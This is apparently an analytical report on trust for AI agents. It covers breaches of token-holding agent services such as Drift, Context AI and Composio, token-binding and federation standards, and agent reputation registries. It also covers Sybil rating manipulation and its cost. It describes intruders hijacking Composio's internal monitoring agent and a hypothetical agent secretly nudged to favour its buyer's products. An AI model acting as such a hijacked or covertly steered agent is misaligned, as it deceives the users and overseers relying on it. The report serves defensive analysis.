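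Drift, an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft, held such tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that an intruder used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The intruder exported large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) gives Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

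The intruder used genuine tokens that were still valid, and nothing in them restricted their use to Drift. The theft did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe, but on 28 August Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruder had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the service as potentially stolen.

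None of these companies could have learned of the danger from a long record of helpful chats, because the danger depended on how well Salesloft protected its customers' tokens. B has the same reason to ask where the invoice agent's tokens will be stored and who else can reach them.

### Agents' tokens in 2026

Services that connect AI agents to other software are attractive targets because they hold many customers' tokens in one place. Intruders broke into at least two of them in the spring of 2026.

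Context AI offered an office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. According to the company's statement, *Security Update* (2026), it detected and stopped an intrusion in March and told one customer it had identified as affected. It learned only in April, partly from the web-hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Vercel was not a Context customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's own settings appear to have permitted.

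That grant exposed other companies too. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then read settings that some customers had stored on Vercel, which can include passwords and keys. The safety of those settings depended on Context's security, even though the customers may never have heard of Context. Vercel also warned that the break-in at Context might affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

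In May, intruders broke into Composio, a platform that stores tokens for AI agents. They first got into an internal AI agent that monitored Composio's systems, then used it to reach the automated systems that repaired faulty connections. Composio (2026) lists 5,001 leaked connections to GitHub, where programmers store code, and a few dozen to other services. These were about 0.3% of its active connections, so the platform must have held well over a million.

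Composio revoked the tokens it could, but some services offered no way to do so, and deleting a connection at Composio did not necessarily disable the token at the other service. Composio asked more than 50 other companies to revoke credentials themselves. It also deleted all of its customers' older access keys, including many that nobody had shown to be stolen, and customers' software stopped working until they created new keys.

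A similar theft in June involved Klue, which sells market intelligence. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), a warning to American brokerage firms, reports that the attackers reached customers' data in Salesforce and several other systems. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Disables Klue App* (2026) reports that they appear to have entered with a credential that Klue had created for an experimental integration and never disabled after abandoning it. Like the Microsoft key from 2016, the credential still worked after it was no longer needed. The attackers then altered Klue's code to collect customers' tokens.

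Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) reports that data theft with stolen tokens often looked the same as an integration's normal work and set off none of the usual login alarms. If someone stole the invoice agent's token, B's log might record the thief's actions as the agent's. The agent's track record would then include the thief's misconduct, and B might have trouble separating it from what the agent did.

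### Better checks and shorter lives

Microsoft fixed the flaw behind Storm-0558 by updating its library to check automatically which accounts a key is valid for. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that all of a cloud provider's services use the same library, so that no team can forget a check. A mistake in that library would affect every service, but the provider would have only one library to fix. These checks would not have stopped the SolarWinds forgeries, which had the correct issuer and audience.

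Replacing signing keys automatically, for example every month, limits how long a stolen key is useful. Microsoft suspects that the theft of the 2016 key was connected to a 2021 break-in by Storm-0558. If so, monthly replacement would have made the key useless long before the 2023 attack. But an intruder who is still inside the issuer's systems can steal each new key. The Cyber Safety Review Board also suggests separate keys for separate customers, so that a thief with one key could reach only one customer's accounts.

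Tokens can also be set to expire sooner. If the invoice agent's access token expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it an hour later can't use it. A stolen refresh token removes much of this protection, because the thief can exchange it for new access tokens. Even a one-hour limit might have been too long for the actor-token flaw, whose finder thought an attacker could have gathered within minutes the information needed to compromise most tenants worldwide.

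Google prefers a different defence, *stateful* tokens, which it records in a database when it issues them and looks up when someone presents them. A forged token fails because it isn't in the database. But the Cyber Safety Review Board notes that outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins can't do this. The database could protect the vendor's own systems from forged tokens, but B would still have to judge a token by its contents.

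### Binding a token to its holder

A *sender-bound* token works only for a program that can prove it holds a particular secret key. Under DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), a version for OAuth, the program signs a new proof for each request. If Drift and Salesforce had bound their tokens this way, someone who copied only the tokens from Drift could not have used them.

Binding fails if the thief also copies the secret key. An intruder who controls the program doesn't need to copy anything, because they can have the program sign their requests. Klue's attackers might have been able to do this, since they could change its code. Binding also doesn't stop someone who has the issuer's signing key, as Storm-0558 did, because they can forge a new token and bind it to their own key.

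NIST combines several of these protections in three federation assurance levels. At every level, the issuer must sign the token, and a relying party may accept the same token only once. The levels differ mainly as follows:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying parties per token | Several allowed | One | One |
| Agreement between the parties | In advance or during login | In advance | In advance |
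| Protection against slipping a stolen or forged token into a login | Recommended | Required | Required |
| What the user presents | Token alone | Token alone | Token plus proof of a key or other authenticator |

NIST describes only Level 3 as protecting against a compromised identity provider. If each employee of an organisation hit by the SolarWinds attackers had registered a security key directly with the cloud service, a forged assertion would not have been enough, because the attackers would also have needed the employee's key.

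The extra protection removes some of the convenience that makes federation attractive, since every user has to register something with every such service. It may also protect an agent less well than a person. A person can keep a security key in a pocket, but the vendor may store both of the agent's keys on one server, where a single break-in would expose them.

NIST allows a relying party such as B to accept level 2 for ordinary actions and require level 3 for those with a higher impact. B could let the agent read invoices at level 2 and ask for the second proof before each payment, which would make it harder for a thief to pay themselves.

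### Rules for whole federations

Agreements between pairs of organisations become impractical in large groups. A hundred organisations that all accept one another's logins would need 4,950 agreements. OpenID Federation, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, replaces these with *trust chains*. A *trust anchor*, such as a national federation of universities, is at the top and signs statements about its members, or about intermediate bodies that sign statements about their own members. Each statement contains the member's public keys and can restrict what the member may do.

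If B trusts the anchor, it can follow the statements from the vendor up to the anchor, check each signature and expiry date, and accept the vendor's logins without a separate agreement. Members can also carry *trust marks*, which are signed statements that a member meets specific requirements, for instance on security or privacy. The anchor can name the bodies allowed to issue a particular mark, and B can ask the issuer whether the mark is still valid.

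A trust chain shows that each body recognised the one below it, and a trust mark shows that somebody judged the member to meet certain requirements. Neither shows whether an intruder has since copied the member's signing key. The assessment behind a mark may also have been poor, as the annual audits of the certificate authority DigiNotar were.

Universities also have rules for responding to break-ins. Someone who steals a researcher's login at one university may use it at a laboratory in another country, whose staff might not know whom to call. Federation members that adopt Sirtfi, the Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity, agree to patch their systems, keep usable logs, name a security contact and help one another during an incident. The federation's directory shows which members have adopted it, and a laboratory can refuse logins from the rest.

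Members generally assess their own compliance with Sirtfi, so an organisation with weak security may sincerely claim to meet it. Even a diligent member can only warn others about problems it has discovered. When Context stopped the intruder in March, it would have had no reason to warn Vercel, because it did not yet know about the stolen tokens.

### Passing on a withdrawal

Once B has accepted a token, the session may last for hours. If the vendor discovers after ten minutes that someone has hijacked the agent, B needs to know at once. *Shared signals*, another OpenID standard, lets the vendor's login service send B a signed message that an account is compromised or that a session should end, so B's software can act without waiting for the token to expire. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers adopt the standard.

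Messages between machines would avoid some of the confusion that followed Storm-0558. Microsoft notified victims by email, text message and pop-up, but some told the FBI they had mistaken the warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password might be fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. He learned only later, from the FBI, that intruders had been in his account.

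A fast signal is of limited use if the breach is discovered late. The Drift thefts began on 8 August and Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, so even an instant signal that day would have arrived twelve days after the thefts began. The issuer may also hesitate to send a signal, since it would be admitting a failure to its customers. An intruder who controls the issuer could suppress genuine signals or send false ones that lock out honest users. B therefore needs its own record of what the agent does and its own way to stop it.

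Shared signals also mostly concern accounts, sessions, devices and credentials. Suppose C finds that the invoice agent has paid a fraudulent supplier. The agent logged in correctly, nobody stole its token, and its permissions allowed the payment. None of the standard messages obviously fits C's complaint, and B could keep accepting the agent's logins without hearing about it.

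## Agent reputation schemes and how they have performed

Several groups have designed schemes to record how agents behave, and C's complaint would fit better in one of these. ERC-8004 has run on public blockchains since January 2026, so anyone can examine its data. Cairn is a small working service. The Agent Trust and Execution Passport and AgentReputation are proposals, and the Agent Name Service covers only an agent's identity.

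### What each scheme records

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should connect its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. None of these schemes connects all four.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry would store independent checks, for instance by a validator that puts down a deposit and repeats the agent's work.

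Feedback under ERC-8004 consists of a number and up to two tags, such as "uptime" or "quality". A client submits it from a *wallet*, an account controlled by a private key, and can attach a file with details such as proof of payment. If the client revokes the feedback, the entry stays visible but is marked as revoked. Whoever consults the registry chooses which clients and tags to include, and the registry returns the average, so agents have no official score.

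An earlier version of Ethereum's specification limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required clients to get an agent's signed permission before giving one. The contracts now in use have neither rule, which makes fake ratings easier but prevents agents from withholding permission from clients who seem likely to complain. In *ERC-8004*, an online discussion of the standard, an AI developer raised the further problem that an agent's registered identity does not include its language model.

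Stone (2026), in *ATEP*, describes the Agent Trust and Execution Passport. Stone works for a company, SwarmSync.AI, and wrote the passport as an individual internet draft, which expires in March 2027 and is not a standard. A marketplace counts an agent's work sessions, calculates the share it completed, lists the websites and kinds of action involved, and signs the result. The agent also gets a trust tier:

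| Tier | Sessions needed | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 0 | Nothing |
| Basic | 10 | Nothing |
| Verified | 50 | A cryptographic key |
| Trusted | 200 | A key and approval by the marketplace's staff |

These thresholds count failed sessions, so an agent with fifty failures and a key would be "verified", and Stone's suggested permissions would then let it fill in login forms. Payments require the "trusted" tier, so a human reviewer could still stop such an agent before it handled money. But an agent's tier never falls automatically, however badly its later sessions go. For trusted agents, Stone also suggests holding back only half of the usual payment until the work is done, and making checks on the work optional. Both suggestions would help an operator who planned to cheat once and disappear.

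The passport also defines success narrowly. A session succeeds if it ends with the status "completed", so an agent that pays the wrong supplier could improve its success rate unless the client recovers the money through a linked payment system. When an agent moves, Stone advises the new marketplace to treat the imported figures as "advisory, not authoritative" and suggests that it might require five local sessions first. An agent active in several marketplaces can combine its passports into one file, which gives a pooled success rate but keeps the separate figures.

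AgentReputation, proposed by Chishti and colleagues, keeps a separate "card" for each kind of work, much as TrustFlow separates reputation by topic. Each entry records the task, how it was checked, how strong the check was, the outcome, the date and any later dispute or penalty. In the example of the $10 million security audit, the experienced debugger has also completed ten security audits, but only automated scanners checked them, so the scheme would reject the agent or demand a larger deposit. The proposal is conceptual and has not been deployed. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to describe such checks to a computer or measure their strength, and that agents could collude with the people who verify their work.

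Cairn, from Chard and colleagues, lets an agent look up a data source, a tool or another agent before using it, and rate it afterwards from 0 to 1. Ratings based on inspection alone count half as much as those based on direct use. The rater can add the task, its reasons and the kinds of failure it saw. Anyone can read the ratings, but submitting one requires an access key. A small AI model can also write ratings automatically after each use of a tool, which takes little effort, but the accuracy of those ratings then depends on that model.

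The Agent Name Service certifies only identity. According to its *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the service uses web domains, certificates and a public log to let one agent check which other agent it is communicating with. The website says, "Applications still decide what a peer may do." Each name includes a version number, which the other schemes lack, but B would still depend on the operator to change the number whenever it changed the model. The specifications are still drafts.

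| | Task type | Stakes | Agent version | Evidence | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Optional tags | No | Not linked to ratings | Optional and unchecked | Client can mark its rating as revoked |
| Passport | Kinds of action and websites | No | No | Totals from the marketplace's logs | Recommended, not required |
| AgentReputation | Separate card for each type | No separate field | No | Yes, graded by strength | Records later disputes and reversals |
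| Cairn | Optional description and tags | No | No separate field | Reasons and a weight | No withdrawal described; ratings fade |
| Agent Name Service | No | No | In the name | Of identity only | Shows whether the registration is current |

None of the five has a field for how much a failure could have cost. B might find a price in an ERC-8004 proof of payment, but B can't tell from a $2 fee for processing an invoice whether the invoice was for $100 or $50,000.

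### Many registrations, few working agents

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the standard's launch on each blockchain to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any of them, so B would have had only identities and ratings to rely on.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
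|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of raising an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Of the 173,473 registrations, only about 12,000 had both a valid file and a declared service. The same description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears in 49,187 of all the registrations, nearly all on BSC. Few owners who left the link to their file empty added one later, and most who did added it within a day. Some empty registrations may still be harmless, because a company can reserve a number before its agent is ready.

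Other researchers found a similar pattern on Ethereum. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents there and found that 67 had a declared service and 628 had any feedback. A single client had written about two-thirds of that feedback. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David), using data to 9 June, classed about 95% of Ethereum's agents as inactive. Registrations are plentiful, however. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 identities, more than twice as many as Xiong and colleagues did.

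Readers of OB-David's post objected that agents may do much of their work without leaving a trace on a blockchain. If so, more agents may be in use than the registry shows. But B still can't get a record of that work from the registry, because nobody entered it.

### Ratings with no sign of a customer

Hardly any ratings had evidence, meaning an attached file that included a proof of payment or named a particular task or tool. The reviewers might still have been real customers who hadn't attached anything, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever authorised a payment of the kind that agents on that chain commonly accept. Only 6.2% had, even though a payment to anybody counted. The test would miss customers who paid in another way.

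Ratings with an attached proof of payment weren't noticeably better than ratings without evidence. On Base, reviewers whom the study flagged as Sybils left 92.6% of each kind. The registry doesn't check the proofs, so a reviewer can invent one.

Even honest ratings may be impossible to average, because the registry doesn't set a scale. On Ethereum, some clients used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100. Averaging the raw numbers from a 4 out of 5 and an 86 out of 100 would give 45, which misrepresents two favourable reviews. On Base, more than 700 "ratings" are revenue figures, some close to 5,000.

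### The price of a better average

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and its operator wants to raise the average to a target T by adding k fake ratings at the maximum value, V. The new average is (nm + kV)/(n + k). Setting this equal to T and solving for k gives

k = n(T − m)/(V − T)

rounded up to a whole number. If the agent has 10 ratings averaging 80 out of 100, reaching 90 takes 10 × 10/10 = 10 fake ratings. At the median fee on Base, they would cost less than three cents.

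Most agents are even cheaper to promote because they have few ratings, with an average of 2.0 per rated agent on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. The median agent needs one more top rating to reach 90, so the median cost in the table is the fee for a single rating. An agent with 3,000 ratings averaging 80 would need another 3,000 top ratings to reach 90, which would still cost only about $8 on Base and $165 on Ethereum.

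The formula treats 100 as the highest possible rating. The contracts in use allow far larger positive and negative numbers, so one rating can ruin an agent's average. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. A careful reader would discard that rating, but a program that simply requests the average from the registry would get a figure that includes it.

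Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales and a median or trimmed average, which one extreme value can't move far. A median helps less when ratings are scarce. If an agent has four honest ratings, five fake ones are enough to determine the median, and posting all five costs about a cent and a half on Base. The researchers therefore also want to limit each reviewer's influence, require evidence of a real interaction, and make influence more expensive as the value at stake rises.

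The amounts at stake have been small so far. The agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of manipulating a typical score, but the researchers did not establish that anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score.

### Reviewers who share a source of money

A new wallet needs a little currency to pay the fee for its first rating. Xiong and colleagues identified who first funded each reviewer's wallet, then who first funded that sender, and so on back to the original source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source as probable Sybils, and linked groups on different blockchains if the same address had funded them. In one group on BSC, 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings on that chain.

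Wallets funded from the same source may have different owners. A digital currency exchange may send first funds to thousands of unrelated customers, and a company may fund wallets for employees who form their own opinions. The method ignores money from smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but it still counts payments that an exchange makes from an ordinary wallet. The true share of Sybils could therefore be lower than the table indicates. Repeated scores and tags in the largest groups make coordination more likely there, though an honest monitoring service that rated every agent automatically might produce a similar pattern.

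The method can also miss Sybils, because an attacker could fund each wallet from a different source or through a smart contract. The researchers traced one contract on Base to its operator and found that it had funded 80 reviewer wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions.

Removing the flagged ratings would leave 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BSC and 86.8% on Base with no rating. For agents with some unflagged ratings, the removal lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 9 on BSC. The increase on BSC means that the flagged reviewers there weren't simply praising agents. Some may have been attacking rivals or running automatic rating programs.

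### Whether scores agree across blockchains

An agent that works on two blockchains has a separate set of ratings on each, so researchers can test whether its reputation on one predicts its reputation on the other. Xiong and colleagues found 629 agents, or 0.4% of all registrations, whose files declared a presence on at least two chains. They found 159 agents with at least one rating on both BSC and Base, and 28 with at least one on both Ethereum and Base. Only two had ratings on both Ethereum and BSC, too few to analyse.

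The researchers calculated the rank correlation between agents' average scores on one chain and their average scores on the other. This correlation is 1 if the agents rank in the same order on both chains and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It was 0.05 for BSC and Base and 0.14 for Ethereum and Base, and neither differed significantly from zero.

The agents may really have performed differently on the two chains, but ratings this poor could produce a low correlation even if every agent performed equally well on both. Nearly all the agents in the first comparison scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, so small differences determined their order. Reviewers on BSC mostly rated conversational qualities such as "personality", while those on Base more often rated financial risk. Many scores are based on a handful of ratings, most of which came from flagged reviewers. The only evidence linking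 the two registrations is the operator's own claim, so some pairs may not be the same agent.

Statisticians can estimate how far noise hides a relationship. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variation in scores on each chain that reflect real differences between agents. If only a tenth of the variation did so on each chain, the observed correlation would be about 0.1 even if the agents' true performance matched perfectly. The BSC and Base result is compatible with that, since its 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.21. With only 28 agents, the interval for Ethereum and Base is much wider, from about −0.25 to 0.5.

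Researchers could help separate the two explanations by randomly splitting each agent's ratings on one chain into halves and checking whether the halves agree. If they don't, the scores are too noisy to show whether performance carries over. If the halves agree but scores still differ between chains, the setting probably matters, although the halves could also agree because the same Sybils wrote both. For now, B can conclude that an ERC-8004 score from one chain is a poor guide to the score on another, but not that an agent's skill fails to transfer.

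### Whether to merge the scores

Xiong and colleagues consider portability a good long-term goal, but they first want reliable scores on each chain and a way to verify that two registrations belong to the same agent. Otherwise, manipulation on the weakest chain would spread to the others.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal by a developer with an agent on three chains, would combine an agent's ratings from different chains under one identity that its owner can't sell. The owner would sign a message to prove control of each registration. The agent's score would include up to 7,000 points for its average rating, with a deduction if it has few ratings. It would also get 500 points for each chain on which it has ratings, up to 2,000. The developer argues that this bonus makes it harder to build a high score on one quiet chain.

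An agent with at least 1,024 ratings and a perfect average on one chain would get 7,000 + 500 = 7,500 points. An agent with as many ratings but an average of 80 across four chains would get 5,600 + 2,000 = 7,600. The second agent would rank higher only because it was on more chains, where ratings cost a few cents or less. The proposal is more careful with penalties, which stay with the agent even if its owner disconnects the chain where the misconduct happened. C's complaint could therefore follow the invoice agent if an authorised party turned it into a penalty.

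### The registry as a store of raw ratings

ERC-8004's defenders can reply that it was never meant to meet the standard critics apply to it. De Rossi and colleagues wrote in their first draft that scoring would probably happen outside the blockchain. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* describes the registry as a "public good information layer" and leaves each marketplace, insurer or other user to decide which ratings to count. From an early stage, Ethereum's specification also included a warning that Sybils could inflate ratings and a prediction that services would emerge to rate the reviewers.

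This is a fair defence of the design. Outsiders could measure the manipulation because the data are public, and B doesn't have to use the average. If B knows A's wallet address, it can look up only A's ratings, which fake reviewers can't affect. B would then be relying on its own opinion of A and using the registry as a convenient place to find A's reference.

The defence is weaker for a company that knows none of the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to rate reviewers did not yet exist. A better formula also can't recover custom experiences that nobody recorded. On BSC and Base, most rated agents would have no ratings left after the flagged ones were removed.

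### How Cairn calculates a score

Cairn uses a more cautious formula than a plain average. It keeps two running totals for each agent or tool, α for good evidence and β for bad, and both start at 1. When a rating s with weight w arrives, the calculation is:

1. Shrink the old evidence according to its age. The parts of α and β above 1 halve every three days.
2. Add w × s to α and w × (1 − s) to β.
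3. Calculate the average, μ = α/(α + β), and the amount of evidence, n = α + β − 2.
4. Calculate the confidence, c = n/(n + 3).
5. Report the score c × μ + (1 − c) × 0.5, together with the confidence.

An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, which distinguishes it from an agent with many average ratings. One rating of zero from a direct user lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458, so a single rating has little effect, whether it is malicious or an accurate warning.

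Old ratings lose weight quickly. If A gave the invoice agent 3,000 perfect ratings in one day, its score would be about 0.999 that evening and 0.65 a month later. Such fast decay suits a web service that may break overnight, but it discards good evidence about an agent whose configuration hasn't changed. It also lets an agent with a bad score recover by waiting. Cairn keeps the original ratings, though, so B could still find C's complaint if it looked beyond the score.

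### Why avoiding bad agents can hide them

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in simulations, with a slightly more cautious confidence setting. Some simulated agents always gave wrong answers, some answered well at first and then badly, and others gave dishonest ratings. When agents with different accuracies received honest ratings, their final scores differed from their true accuracy by an average of 0.017. Before the simulation ended, the formula also detected 95% of the agents that started well and then turned bad.

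These results depended on an honest majority. Dishonest raters almost never made an honest agent look bad while they were a minority, but as their numbers approached half, nearly every honest agent came under suspicion. Groups that praised their own members also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. If the Sybil flags on ERC-8004 are even roughly right, honest reviewers are a minority on all three blockchains, so replacing the average with Cairn's formula would probably not make those ratings reliable.

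The researchers also varied how agents chose whom to work with, and measured how well the scores identified agents that always gave wrong answers. They used F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of bad agents caught, and equals 1 when both are 100%.

| How agents chose a partner | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often if its score was higher | 0.94 |
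| Only with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

If every accusation was correct, an F1 of 0.07 would mean that the scores caught only about 4% of the bad agents. The strict rule prevents further evidence from being collected, even though it looks safest. In this simulation, one rating of zero takes a new agent's score to about 0.47 and its confidence to 0.17, so the agent fails both tests and gets no more work. Nobody can then confirm that it is bad, and as the one rating fades, its score drifts back towards that of an untried agent.

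The strict rule may still protect those who follow it, since they stop using the bad agent. But it harms others who consult the record later, because they find almost no warning there. The rule would also exclude honest newcomers, because an unrated agent has no confidence score to meet the minimum. With the second method, in which agents with low scores still got occasional work, the scores identified bad agents nearly as well as when agents were chosen at random. For payments, B could get similar evidence at less risk by giving an agent it doubts old invoices with known answers and publishing the results.

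Warnings that do exist can also be hard to find. Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search on 933 real ratings of 218 tools and data sources, using descriptions of past tasks as queries. For most entries, the right one appeared in the top five results 72% of the time, but for those with mainly bad ratings it appeared only 34% of the time. Reports of failure tend to resemble the original task description less than reports of success do. If B searched for invoice agents and C's agent didn't appear, B shouldn't conclude that nobody had complained about it.

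Cairn's ratings of agents themselves have had only a limited test. An AI model rated three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The ratings barely correlated with the popularity points the agents earned there. A second model largely agreed with the first on the comments it also rated (correlation 0.85). But both models judged what the agents wrote, so B would not know whether a highly rated agent could process an invoice.

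## What certificates and federated logins can teach agent reputation

Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, argues that to be trustworthy, agents need public names that anyone can look up, like those the domain name system gave websites. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and would gain if every agent needed one. He writes that the Agent Name Service, to which GoDaddy contributed, lets a business verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether its owner or software has changed. He expects that without a shared standard, each large platform will build a closed system whose agents work best with its own partners.

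### What the web's methods cover

The web offers good methods for naming, keys, logs and revocation. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft from April, apply them to agents roughly as follows:

1. The operator chooses a name that combines a version number with a domain it controls, such as version 1.0.0 of payments.example.com.
2. A registration authority checks that the operator really controls the domain.
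3. The agent gets one certificate for the domain, which can stay the same across versions, and another for this version only.
4. The authority enters the registration in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
5. The operator registers a new version whenever it changes the software. If the authority detects that someone else has taken over the domain, it must revoke the old registration.

In the draft's main example, a company's payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier, and an impostor has set up a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. Registration alone wouldn't expose the impostor, who controls the look-alike domain and could register an agent there. The payment agent would have to already know the supplier's real domain, or look for an optional extra such as a legal entity identifier, a code that identifies the company itself.

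Sine's own example is harder to detect. A supplier buys the AI agent that a customer uses to compare suppliers, keeps the software and domain name, and nudges the agent towards the supplier's own products. The service watches for a change in the domain's registrant, so it might detect a sale of the domain. But if the supplier bought the whole company that owned the domain, the registrant could stay the same. The nudge could be one new line in the agent's instructions. The service's monitor compares the agent's domain records and published description with the log, and an operator can edit the instructions without changing either. Courtney and colleagues say their mechanisms prove which version the operator declared, and when.

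They leave conduct to outside auditors, who would assess how well the operator runs its business, and to competing scoring services, which would rate the agent from its transactions and disputes. A service that attached its scores to the domain would carry them over from one version to the next, even if the model had changed. The log links each version to the previous one, so a more careful service could score each version separately. Sine's argument is therefore convincing on who operates the invoice agent, but it doesn't help B decide how much A's 3,000 invoices should count.

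### Five lessons that carry over

Certificates and logins have failed in ways that a reputation scheme could repeat. This table applies five lessons from those failures to the blockchain standard ERC-8004 and to Stone's proposed passport, a signed summary of an agent's sessions in one marketplace.

| Lesson | Incident | ERC-8004 | Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what an issuer may vouch for | An intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, signed certificates for Google | Not met | Partly met |
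| Make the receiver check scope | In the Storm-0558 attack, Microsoft's mail service accepted a consumer key for government mail | Partly met | Partly met |
| Publish what issuers sign | Microsoft didn't log the creation of its actor tokens | Met | Not met |
| Judge issuers on their own record | Google removed Entrust after years of compliance failures | Not met yet | Not met |
| Plan withdrawal in advance | Composio had no way to revoke some of the tokens that intruders stole | Partly met | Partly met |

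Under ERC-8004, any wallet may rate any agent for anything, unless the wallet belongs to the agent's owner or operator. A passport is harder to abuse because each marketplace calculates it from its own sessions, so a thief with one marketplace's key could fake a track record only there. However, any platform can publish a key on its website and start signing passports, so a fraudster could set up a marketplace instead of stealing a key.

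B can filter the ERC-8004 registry's ratings by client and tag, but few ratings include evidence of what the task was. Stone requires a receiving marketplace to check the signature, the issuer's web address and the date, but not whether the old work resembles the new. Under the suggested permissions, an agent that has spent 200 sessions collecting data from websites may fill in payment forms once a reviewer approves it. If the reviewer ignores what kind of work the agent has done, the marketplace repeats Microsoft's mistake with the consumer key.

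ERC-8004 does best on publication, because anyone can read its ratings. A passport depends on a log that only the marketplace can read, so if a public passport lists eight failed sessions, C can't check whether they include the payment to the fraudulent supplier. Stone recommends that the agent sign the passport too, to protect against a dishonest marketplace. The agent's signature would help if the marketplace understated the agent's successes, but the agent's operator has little reason to refuse to sign an inflated passport.

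Neither scheme yet judges its issuers the way Google judged Entrust. Reviewers' histories are public under ERC-8004, so somebody could judge them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* mentions one service, Helixa, that ignores the registry's average and calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but only Helixa's users benefit. A passport doesn't show how accurate the issuer's earlier passports were.

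Only the client who wrote an ERC-8004 rating can revoke it, so a false rating stays in the average unless its author withdraws it. Stone recommends, but doesn't require, that issuers offer a way to check whether a passport has been withdrawn, and acknowledges that an issuer can't delete copies that others hold. The draft advises accepting only passports updated within the past 24 hours. This could work like a short-lived certificate, since a passport that isn't updated would go out of date within a day even if nobody announced its withdrawal.

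### Where the comparison fails

Even a scheme that met all five lessons would have to deal with a different kind of claim.

| | Certificate | Login token | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | This key belongs to this domain | This user has just logged in | This agent has behaved well and probably will again |
| Can the issuer check it first? | Yes | Yes | Only the part about the past |
| Typical life | Up to 200 days | Minutes or hours | No natural end |
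| Usual reason to withdraw it | A stolen key or a mistaken issue | A hijacked account | Worsening conduct |
| Who can exclude a bad issuer | A few browser makers | Each relying party | Each relying party |

A certificate authority can check who controls a domain before it signs, and if it signs for the wrong party, that one certificate proves the mistake. A reference for an agent is harder to refute, because one failure usually isn't enough. Suppose A reports that the agent fails on one invoice in 1,000, and the agent then fails within its first 300 invoices at B. That would happen about 26% of the time even if A were exactly right, so B can't conclude that A misled it. Somebody would have to compare many of A's references with later results before excluding A as an issuer.

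Withdrawal also needs a trigger. Key theft happens on a particular day, even if nobody notices at first, but an agent's conduct can worsen gradually. Its failure rate might double from 0.1% to 0.2% as suppliers adopt new invoice formats. In the next 1,000 invoices, A would then have a 59% chance of seeing at least two failures, compared with 26% at the old rate, so two failures would be weak evidence that anything had changed. Expiry suits this problem better than revocation because it needs no trigger.

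Public logs are less useful for references, too. A domain's owner can recognise a forged certificate in a log, but hardly anyone outside A could recognise a false reference. If A posts a perfect rating for an agent that underpaid a supplier, the log preserves the rating and its date, but readers can't see that the rating is wrong. The supplier may know about the underpayment but has no reason to read the log.

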